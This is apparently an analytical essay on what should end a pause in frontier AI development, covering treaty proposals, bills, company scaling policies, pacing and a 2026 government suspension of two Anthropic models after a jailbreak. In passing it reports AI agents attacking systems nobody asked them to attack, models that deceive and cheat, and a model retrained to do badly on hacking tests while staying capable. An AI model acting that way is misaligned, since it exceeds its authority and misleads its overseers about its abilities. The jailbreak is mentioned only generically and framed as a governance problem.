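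Smaller changes would be easier. A technical body could propose a higher or lower compute cap, subject to a veto by either government, and could exempt work it considered safe, such as safety evaluations or medical AI. It would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the cap needed to change. This process could support a staged restart, but Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to detect whether models were becoming stronger than the cap was meant to allow.

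Proponents of a pause with no end date argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, and leaders who had prepared for a long pause could shorten it. This is a good argument against setting a date, but proponents still need to say what an adequate record of solved problems would look like. The halt makes this harder, because researchers would build up their record on models below the cap, and the decision to restart would be about models well above it.

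### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and recommends that they try to bring it about, a course it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, hold AI at about the level of top human experts for several years, and then keep a formal pause until 2040 while researchers improve alignment.

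*A short summary of AI 2040* explains that the Plan A deal would slow the race but let research on aligning and controlling AI advance. It contrasts this with Plan S, which it describes as a complete and permanent pause, although Scher and colleagues intend their pause to end once development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The plans differ more in the evidence they would produce. Under Plan A, safety researchers could study models much closer to the ones they were worried about, but those models would then exist, and somebody might steal or misuse them.

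The year 2040 is specific to the scenario, and a real deal might need more or less time. Writing for the AI Futures Project in December 2026, Lifland proposes that a pause should end once people know "with high confidence" how to build existentially dangerous AI safely. Lifland does not believe this is only a year or two away, even if companies use AI to speed up the research. The governments that made the deal would presumably judge whether the condition had been met.

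### A bill that waits for a regulator

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

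In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary written before the bill was introduced, Sanders and Casar also wanted the new agency to have established processes for reviewing models. A board of AI experts would advise the agency. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

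This restart condition depends on the regulator, like the one for the American biology projects that have been waiting since 2025 for officials to finish new rules. Developers could do nothing to meet it, and the department could meet it without anyone learning more about how to make AI safe. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted it over could fill them quickly and issue minimal rules. The sponsors' best defence is that the pause only has to last until the department can judge safety, which it would then do before letting companies deploy advanced systems.

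But the end of the pause might legalise very little. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a commentary hostile to the bill, quotes a provision that forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If the department agreed, frontier models would stay illegal after the pause ended, and only another act of Congress could change that.

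Sanders had proposed a different condition in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That law would also have to be one that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress therefore could not lift the halt by accident, but it could easily prolong it by failing to agree on a law.

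The last column of the table shows what would happen under each proposal if the judge never reached a decision, and therefore who bears the burden of proof.

| Proposal | What would end the halt | Judge | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months pass | None named | Laboratories can resume |
| PauseAI | People know how to build AI safely and keep it under democratic control | An international agency | The halt continues, for ever if necessary |
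| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | At the earliest, scientific consensus and public buy-in | None named | The ban continues |
| Plan S, 2025 | Suggested conditions include a record of success in alignment | The United States and China, jointly | The halt continues |
| Plan A, 2026 | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely | Presumably the governments in the deal | The limits continue while the deal holds |
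| Data centre bill, March 2026 | A new law expressly ends it | Congress | The halt continues |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | A new department is fully staffed and has set rules | None reported | The pause continues, and the ban on superintelligence is permanent anyway |

### Ending a pause because it has failed

Most of these proposals would end the pause once people have learned to build AI safely, or at least once a regulator can check whether it is safe. A pause could also end because it had stopped working. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might suspect a secret project of building superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Those leaders would then have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

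The AI Futures Project says it would resume development without proof of safety if talks with China failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race "come what may". Lifland hopes the initial pause would help the talks by showing China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed anyway, the United States would resume development slowly while trying to slow China down.

Neither part of that condition concerns the safety of AI. A laboratory that could not show its next model was safe before the talks collapsed still could not show it afterwards. The evidence for the condition would come from diplomats and intelligence agencies, and somebody would have to decide when slow talks had failed.

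The argument for resuming anyway is that if a rival is going to build superintelligence, staying stopped no longer prevents it, and it may be better for a more careful developer to build it first. This depends on the developer really being more careful and on the rival being willing and able to continue. There might be little time to check whether these conditions hold. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

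Lifland treats a determined rival as a reason to end a general pause, but Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats the same rivalry as a reason not to start one. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that it is possible to build AI safely, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently".

Planning for the talks to fail can also make failure more likely. If both governments plan to resume as soon as the other seems intent on racing, both have a reason to keep their laboratories ready, and each may mistake the other's preparations for a race. Lifland insists on resuming slowly, which helps because each side then has less to gain from declaring that the talks have failed. It would help more if the two sides agreed in advance on what counted as failure, such as a confirmed training run above the cap that the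 other government refused to stop.

Plan S tries to stop countries from using withdrawal to restart development. A country may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a formula borrowed from existing arms treaties. During those months, it must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A country that obeyed these terms could not resume, but a country that had decided to race would probably not obey them. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the non-proliferation treaty.

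### Who would have to agree?

Measuring "scientific consensus" would require deciding which scientists to count. To estimate how many people an agreement might have to monitor, Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000. The company staff know the most about frontier models, but many of them would profit from a restart. Conference attendees are more independent, though many have never worked on safety. Neither group has many experts on biological weapons or arms control.

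The share of experts who must agree matters just as much, and so does the level of risk they must agree on. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 per cent gave a lower figure. If a treaty had allowed development to resume once most experts put the chance of disaster below 10 per cent, the field would have met that condition in the year of the first open letter. The same survey would not have been enough if the treaty had required nine in ten experts to agree, or had set the limit at one in a thousand.

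Experts can also agree and be wrong. NASA's engineers thought the design of the shuttle's foam ramp was sound until a large piece came off during the first flight after the loss of Columbia. Agreement is weaker evidence when everyone relies on the same data, as the aviation regulators relied on Boeing's. Under a pause, most of the data on frontier models would come from a handful of companies.

A supporter of the consensus condition could reply that nobody needs a precise threshold yet. As long as a third of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there is no consensus that superintelligence would be safe, however one defines "consensus". Developers would also have to persuade people outside their companies, which they would not have to do if the condition were a private judgement of "high confidence".

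This is a good reason to leave the number open at the start of a pause, but a poor one near the end. By then, people would know which result each definition gave and could choose the one that suited them. NASA's managers did something similar when they changed how they calculated debris risk after seeing the worst-case figures. Governments could avoid this by naming a panel and a voting rule early. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which AI safety institutes would decide when the risks had become unacceptable and a pause had to begin. Having the same institutes judge when the pause could end would at least settle who counted as an expert.

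### What would a proof have to show?

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion follows from exact assumptions. Programmers can already prove some useful facts about software, such as that a program will never read parts of the computer's memory it is not permitted to read. To do so, they need exact descriptions of the program and of what it must never do.

A frontier model's code and weights determine exactly what it computes, but the weights are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and Scher and colleagues point out that people looking at them can't say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice. Stating exactly what the model must never do is even harder. "Never read this part of memory" refers only to the computer, whereas "never cause a catastrophe" refers to people, laboratories and power grids, so a proof that the model obeys the second rule would need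 a mathematical description of those as well. If that description left out the possibility that a user could combine two harmless answers into a recipe for a weapon, the proof could be valid and the model still dangerous.

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed a more modest version of this approach. It has three parts: a model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes count as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The verifier could prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. This would be a much better restart condition than a bare guarantee, because somebody would have to write down the acceptable probability and the assumptions, and critics could challenge them. Even if finding the proof became easy, people would still need ordinary evidence to judge whether the model of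 the world was good enough.

PauseAI also describes its aim as a pause until "we can prove AI can be built safely", where "prove" may have its everyday sense of showing something convincingly rather than mathematically. If so, the condition is much the same as Lifland's "high confidence", and somebody still has to decide how small the remaining chance of catastrophe must be.

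## What must be shown before a single halted AI model may proceed?

Under a conditional pause, a developer stops work on a model only when a test shows that it has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Work resumes once the developer has shown that stated safeguards are in place. A general pause, by contrast, stops every developer, including those whose next model might have been harmless.

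A pause that starts only when a test finds a danger is easier to agree on than a general pause, because nobody has to give anything up until then. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that companies trying to build human-level AI should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Like Plan A, this approach would let researchers study more dangerous models, at the risk that somebody steals one. But if the test misses the danger, there is no pause.

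### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, who wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, designed a conditional pause that would cover several companies at once. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could use.
2. If a model turns out to have such a capability, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
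3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed the test, and tries to make it safer. It also prepares controls, such as limits on who may use the model.
5. The developers resume once the model reaches a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the safety threshold in the fifth step could be higher than the danger threshold that started the pause, so that a model would have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Suppose a model is allowed to solve at most 15 of 50 hacking tasks but solves 20. The developer retrains it until it solves only 14 and passes. The model may have learned only to do badly on those tasks and still be good at hacking. Fifty new tasks that the developer had never seen would give much better evidence.

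The developer might instead leave the ability in place and control who can use it. Repeating the original test would then be pointless, because it measures what the model can do, which hasn't changed. The evidence would have to come from people trying to get past the controls. Alaga and Schuett set neither threshold and expect the decision-maker to need discretion, so most of the restart condition is still undefined.

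It is also unclear how long the other developers should wait. Their models have not failed anything, and they will probably want to resume before the company that caused the pause does. A leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. A judge from outside the competing companies would help, but whether they can agree on one depends on competition law.

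### The antitrust problem

American law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or sell their products.

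A good safety reason might not protect companies that agree to a pause from antitrust liability. The US Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost an antitrust case could have to pay three times the damages. Features such as a firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

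Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead finds that the legal risk differs between them.

| Version | Who decides that work may resume | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pause voluntarily under public pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Developers sign a contract with each other | The developers together | High |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a direct contract, but still present |
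| The law requires developers to pause | A regulator, advised by the auditor | Mostly disappears |

The voluntary version is legally safe, but it leaves the restart decision to the company that wants to restart. A legal requirement would solve both problems, and Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually adopt one. Until then, they favour the single auditor.

Exemptions are no easier to get in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. The closest it has offered since is some protection for competitors who set joint sustainability standards.

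This matters because companies have started offering to pause if others do. According to Felstead, Anthropic had written by June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier promise sounded much less dependent on its rivals. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the companies' safety frameworks. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company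 could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Training could resume once the safeguards for the next level were in place, although Anthropic had not yet defined the highest levels.

The promise had an exception in a footnote, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

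The 2024 version also dropped tests fixed in advance, because Anthropic thought they could miss new dangers or stop harmless models. Instead, the company had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This made the policy more adaptable, but made it harder for an outsider to tell when the company ought to stop.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, mainly because of the risk that models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. In the same month it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. That may well be right, but NASA's managers also had reasons for changing their debris calculations. A company that relaxes a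 standard in the month it has to meet it will have trouble convincing outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. It explained that its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

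Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

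The argument about competition is only a reason for a company not to pause alone. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a deeper problem for any conditional pause, because a company that can't tell whether a model has crossed one will also struggle to tell when it is safe to resume.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could force an expensive pause. They were unhappy with the change at first, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Others felt misled, including one critic who, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company.

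### What the companies' frameworks say now

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or one that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic changed the definition in July so that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if AI was offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

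In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The delay can end because a rival has caught up, even if the model is no safer. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

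Neither promise applies if only some competitors are careful, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. The chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer normally judge the evidence. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, must also approve.

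OpenAI's framework of April 2025 used two danger levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to harm, so it also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, and it said it would halt development of such a model until it had. The company's leaders decided whether a model could proceed, after advice from an internal safety group.

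Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a safety case before the company released a model that had reached a "critical capability level", and an internal governance body had to find the case adequate. The company's first framework, from May 2024, was more explicit about stopping. Under it, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause release or development, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without those safeguards.

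All three companies have judged their own evidence and left themselves room to respond to competitors. Google DeepMind said that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted them. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it had to say so publicly and keep its protection stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's exception is better than Anthropic's because part of the restart condition still applies when a competitor behaves badly.

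### Pacing instead of pausing

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies slow down before any model had failed a test. By pacing, he meant that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He gave two reasons for the change: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

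Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act, deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is a stronger case for slowing down than against stopping, since researchers could also study existing models during a pause.

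In November Amodei set out five principles for American legislation. Lifland quotes much of the detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have roughly an employee's access to each company.
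- **A speed limit.** Companies would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The last principle would write a conditional pause into law and take the final decision away from the companies. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem. A company that satisfied the government would still be responsible for harm caused by its own carelessness, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

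Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small version of the speed limit. Its six-week delay to pretraining is closer to a conditional pause, but no model had failed a test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company mainly wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision. The passage does not explain how to measure the higher standard, so an outsider could see training begin in January without knowing whether Anthropic had met it.

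OpenAI supports pacing in principle. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei within a day of the September essay and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

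Altman has been less specific than Amodei about what OpenAI would hold back, or for how long. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October he explained to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would have difficulty getting all the frontier developers to agree on one.

### A fixed wait or a safety test?

Amodei's list includes both a time-based rule, the waiting period, and an evidence-based one, the power to block a model until its safeguards improve. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compares rules of both kinds. Under its time-based rule, a company would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. An auditor would need to know when training ended and which models the company's researchers were using, but would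 not have to judge whether any model was safe.

Their evidence-based rule would set a maximum level of risk, and independent assessors would decide whether each company was below it. Their example is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. That limit is not strict, since a company that stayed just below it for a year would run a total risk of about 11 per cent.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit is the best rule in theory because it rewards safety. A company might choose a much less efficient but safer way of building AI if that allowed it to proceed, whereas a fixed wait delays safe and dangerous models equally. But assessing risk requires judgement, which an incompetent or malicious government could misuse. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with simpler rules and work up to the risk limit.

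Lifland objects to Amodei's fifth principle on similar grounds. He argues that safety cases are currently the wrong basis for pacing, and would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. He still thinks the government should have the power to block a model. Disputes over the government's judgement would be unavoidable, but he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

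### How much time would a wait buy?

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve. According to Lifland, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue.

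These figures are medians from wide ranges of possible results, and Lifland describes the two estimates for the longer wait as highly uncertain. They also rest on generous assumptions. The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait depend on the rule beginning in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to an AI model. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier, and the estimate of its effect depends on the company keeping the commitment throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. However, Lifland thinks the estimated effect of the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

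Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as Lifland and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new AI model. Researchers limit the delay by carrying on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Their result does not independently confirm Lifland's, since any mistake in the shared model would affect both.

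A rougher calculation also suggests that 14 days is very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each wait.

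But a delay can be useful even if it hardly slows AI down. If Anthropic makes its model weights much harder to steal by January, the six weeks will have served their main purpose. Evaluators could use a waiting period to test a model before it starts work on its successor. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

Under Amodei's speed limit, the agency could set a fixed wait to guarantee some time for testing, and extend it if the results were bad. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, though, inconclusive results would not stop the company unless the law required it to show good results first.

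## What happened when AI systems were stopped and restored?

The US government forced two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market in June 2026 and lifted its restrictions 18 days later. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong protections against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

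### The June suspension

Researchers at Amazon reported that they had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In response, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic on 12 June not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order took effect immediately and applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

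Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Its legal basis, export controls, was also doubtful because Fable 5's customers send requests and receive answers but never get a copy of the model.

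In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new frontier models if the standard applied to every developer. It later found that several weaker models, including some from its rivals, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. The administration's complaint was partly about how Anthropic had responded. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said the episode had damaged trust.

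The order stopped people from using the two models but left Anthropic free to develop them further and train their successors. Some of Anthropic's foreign staff may have worked more slowly without access to the two models. But Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development.

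### What Anthropic had to do

The Commerce Department had not published any condition for ending the suspension. Six days after the order, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to withdraw it and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for a reply by 26 June.

On that day, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he considered the safeguards appropriate, but that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. Fable 5 stayed off the market, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes some sense, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, and safeguards matter much more when a model is open to the public.

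Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), his letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

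Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company promised to give government evaluators early access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and compute for joint research. These promises should help officials find the next problem sooner, but they are not evidence that Fable 5 was any safer on 30 June than on 12 June.

The repair was a new misuse classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The export controls on Mythos 5 had also been lifted, but Anthropic restored it only to the approved American organisations and kept negotiating with the government over wider access. Mythos 5 was still restricted on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026).

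### Who checked the 99 per cent?

The 99 per cent figure comes from Anthropic. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say that CAISI measured the 99 per cent, and Thomas and colleagues mention no percentage required of the classifier in their account of Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's wording suggests that CAISI's praise covered the old safeguards too. If so, the government's testers thought highly of the protections in place when Lutnick issued his order.

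The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts Anthropic made and how much they varied. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The real chance may be much lower, because a classifier that blocks a request once will probably block a similar one. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

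The new classifier fixed a specific fault, and the 99 per cent figure does not cover jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A restart condition that required complete resistance would therefore keep every frontier model off the market, but almost any model could return if developers only had to fix the latest jailbreak.

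Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to find. If the scale and an agreed threshold had existed in June, Anthropic and the government could have argued about a score. Because the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to, somebody else should set the threshold.

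The government has not set a standard for its export controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's final letter has no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and were not required to. The same official could therefore stop a model, decide what was enough to restore it, and stop it again.

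### Vetting before release

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme would cover models with advanced hacking abilities, and the head of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified.

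The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. It does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming during those 30 days. Because the tests are classified, outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had treated two companies' models alike.

OpenAI went through a similar process before the scheme existed. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, but released it only to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and does not want such a process to become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government supported a wider release soon afterwards unless further testing raised concerns. On paper, the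 burden of proof was therefore on the government, whereas Fable 5 had to stay off the market until Lutnick was satisfied.

CAISI did the extra testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Sol went on general release on 9 July. News reports described this as government approval, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). If that is right, the government had not officially stopped anything, so it had no restart condition to publish. OpenAI had nevertheless held back its best model for two weeks, having just seen what happened to Anthropic's.

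### Driverless cars under a permit system

California already had a permit system when it first had to take driverless cars off the road. A company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public, and the DMV can suspend those permits if it considers the cars unsafe.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials a video that ended before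 the car pulled over.

The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for its permits again. The DMV set no time limit and said it would approve the application only once it was satisfied that Cruise had met the requirements. In the meantime, Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, so its engineers could keep working on the problem.

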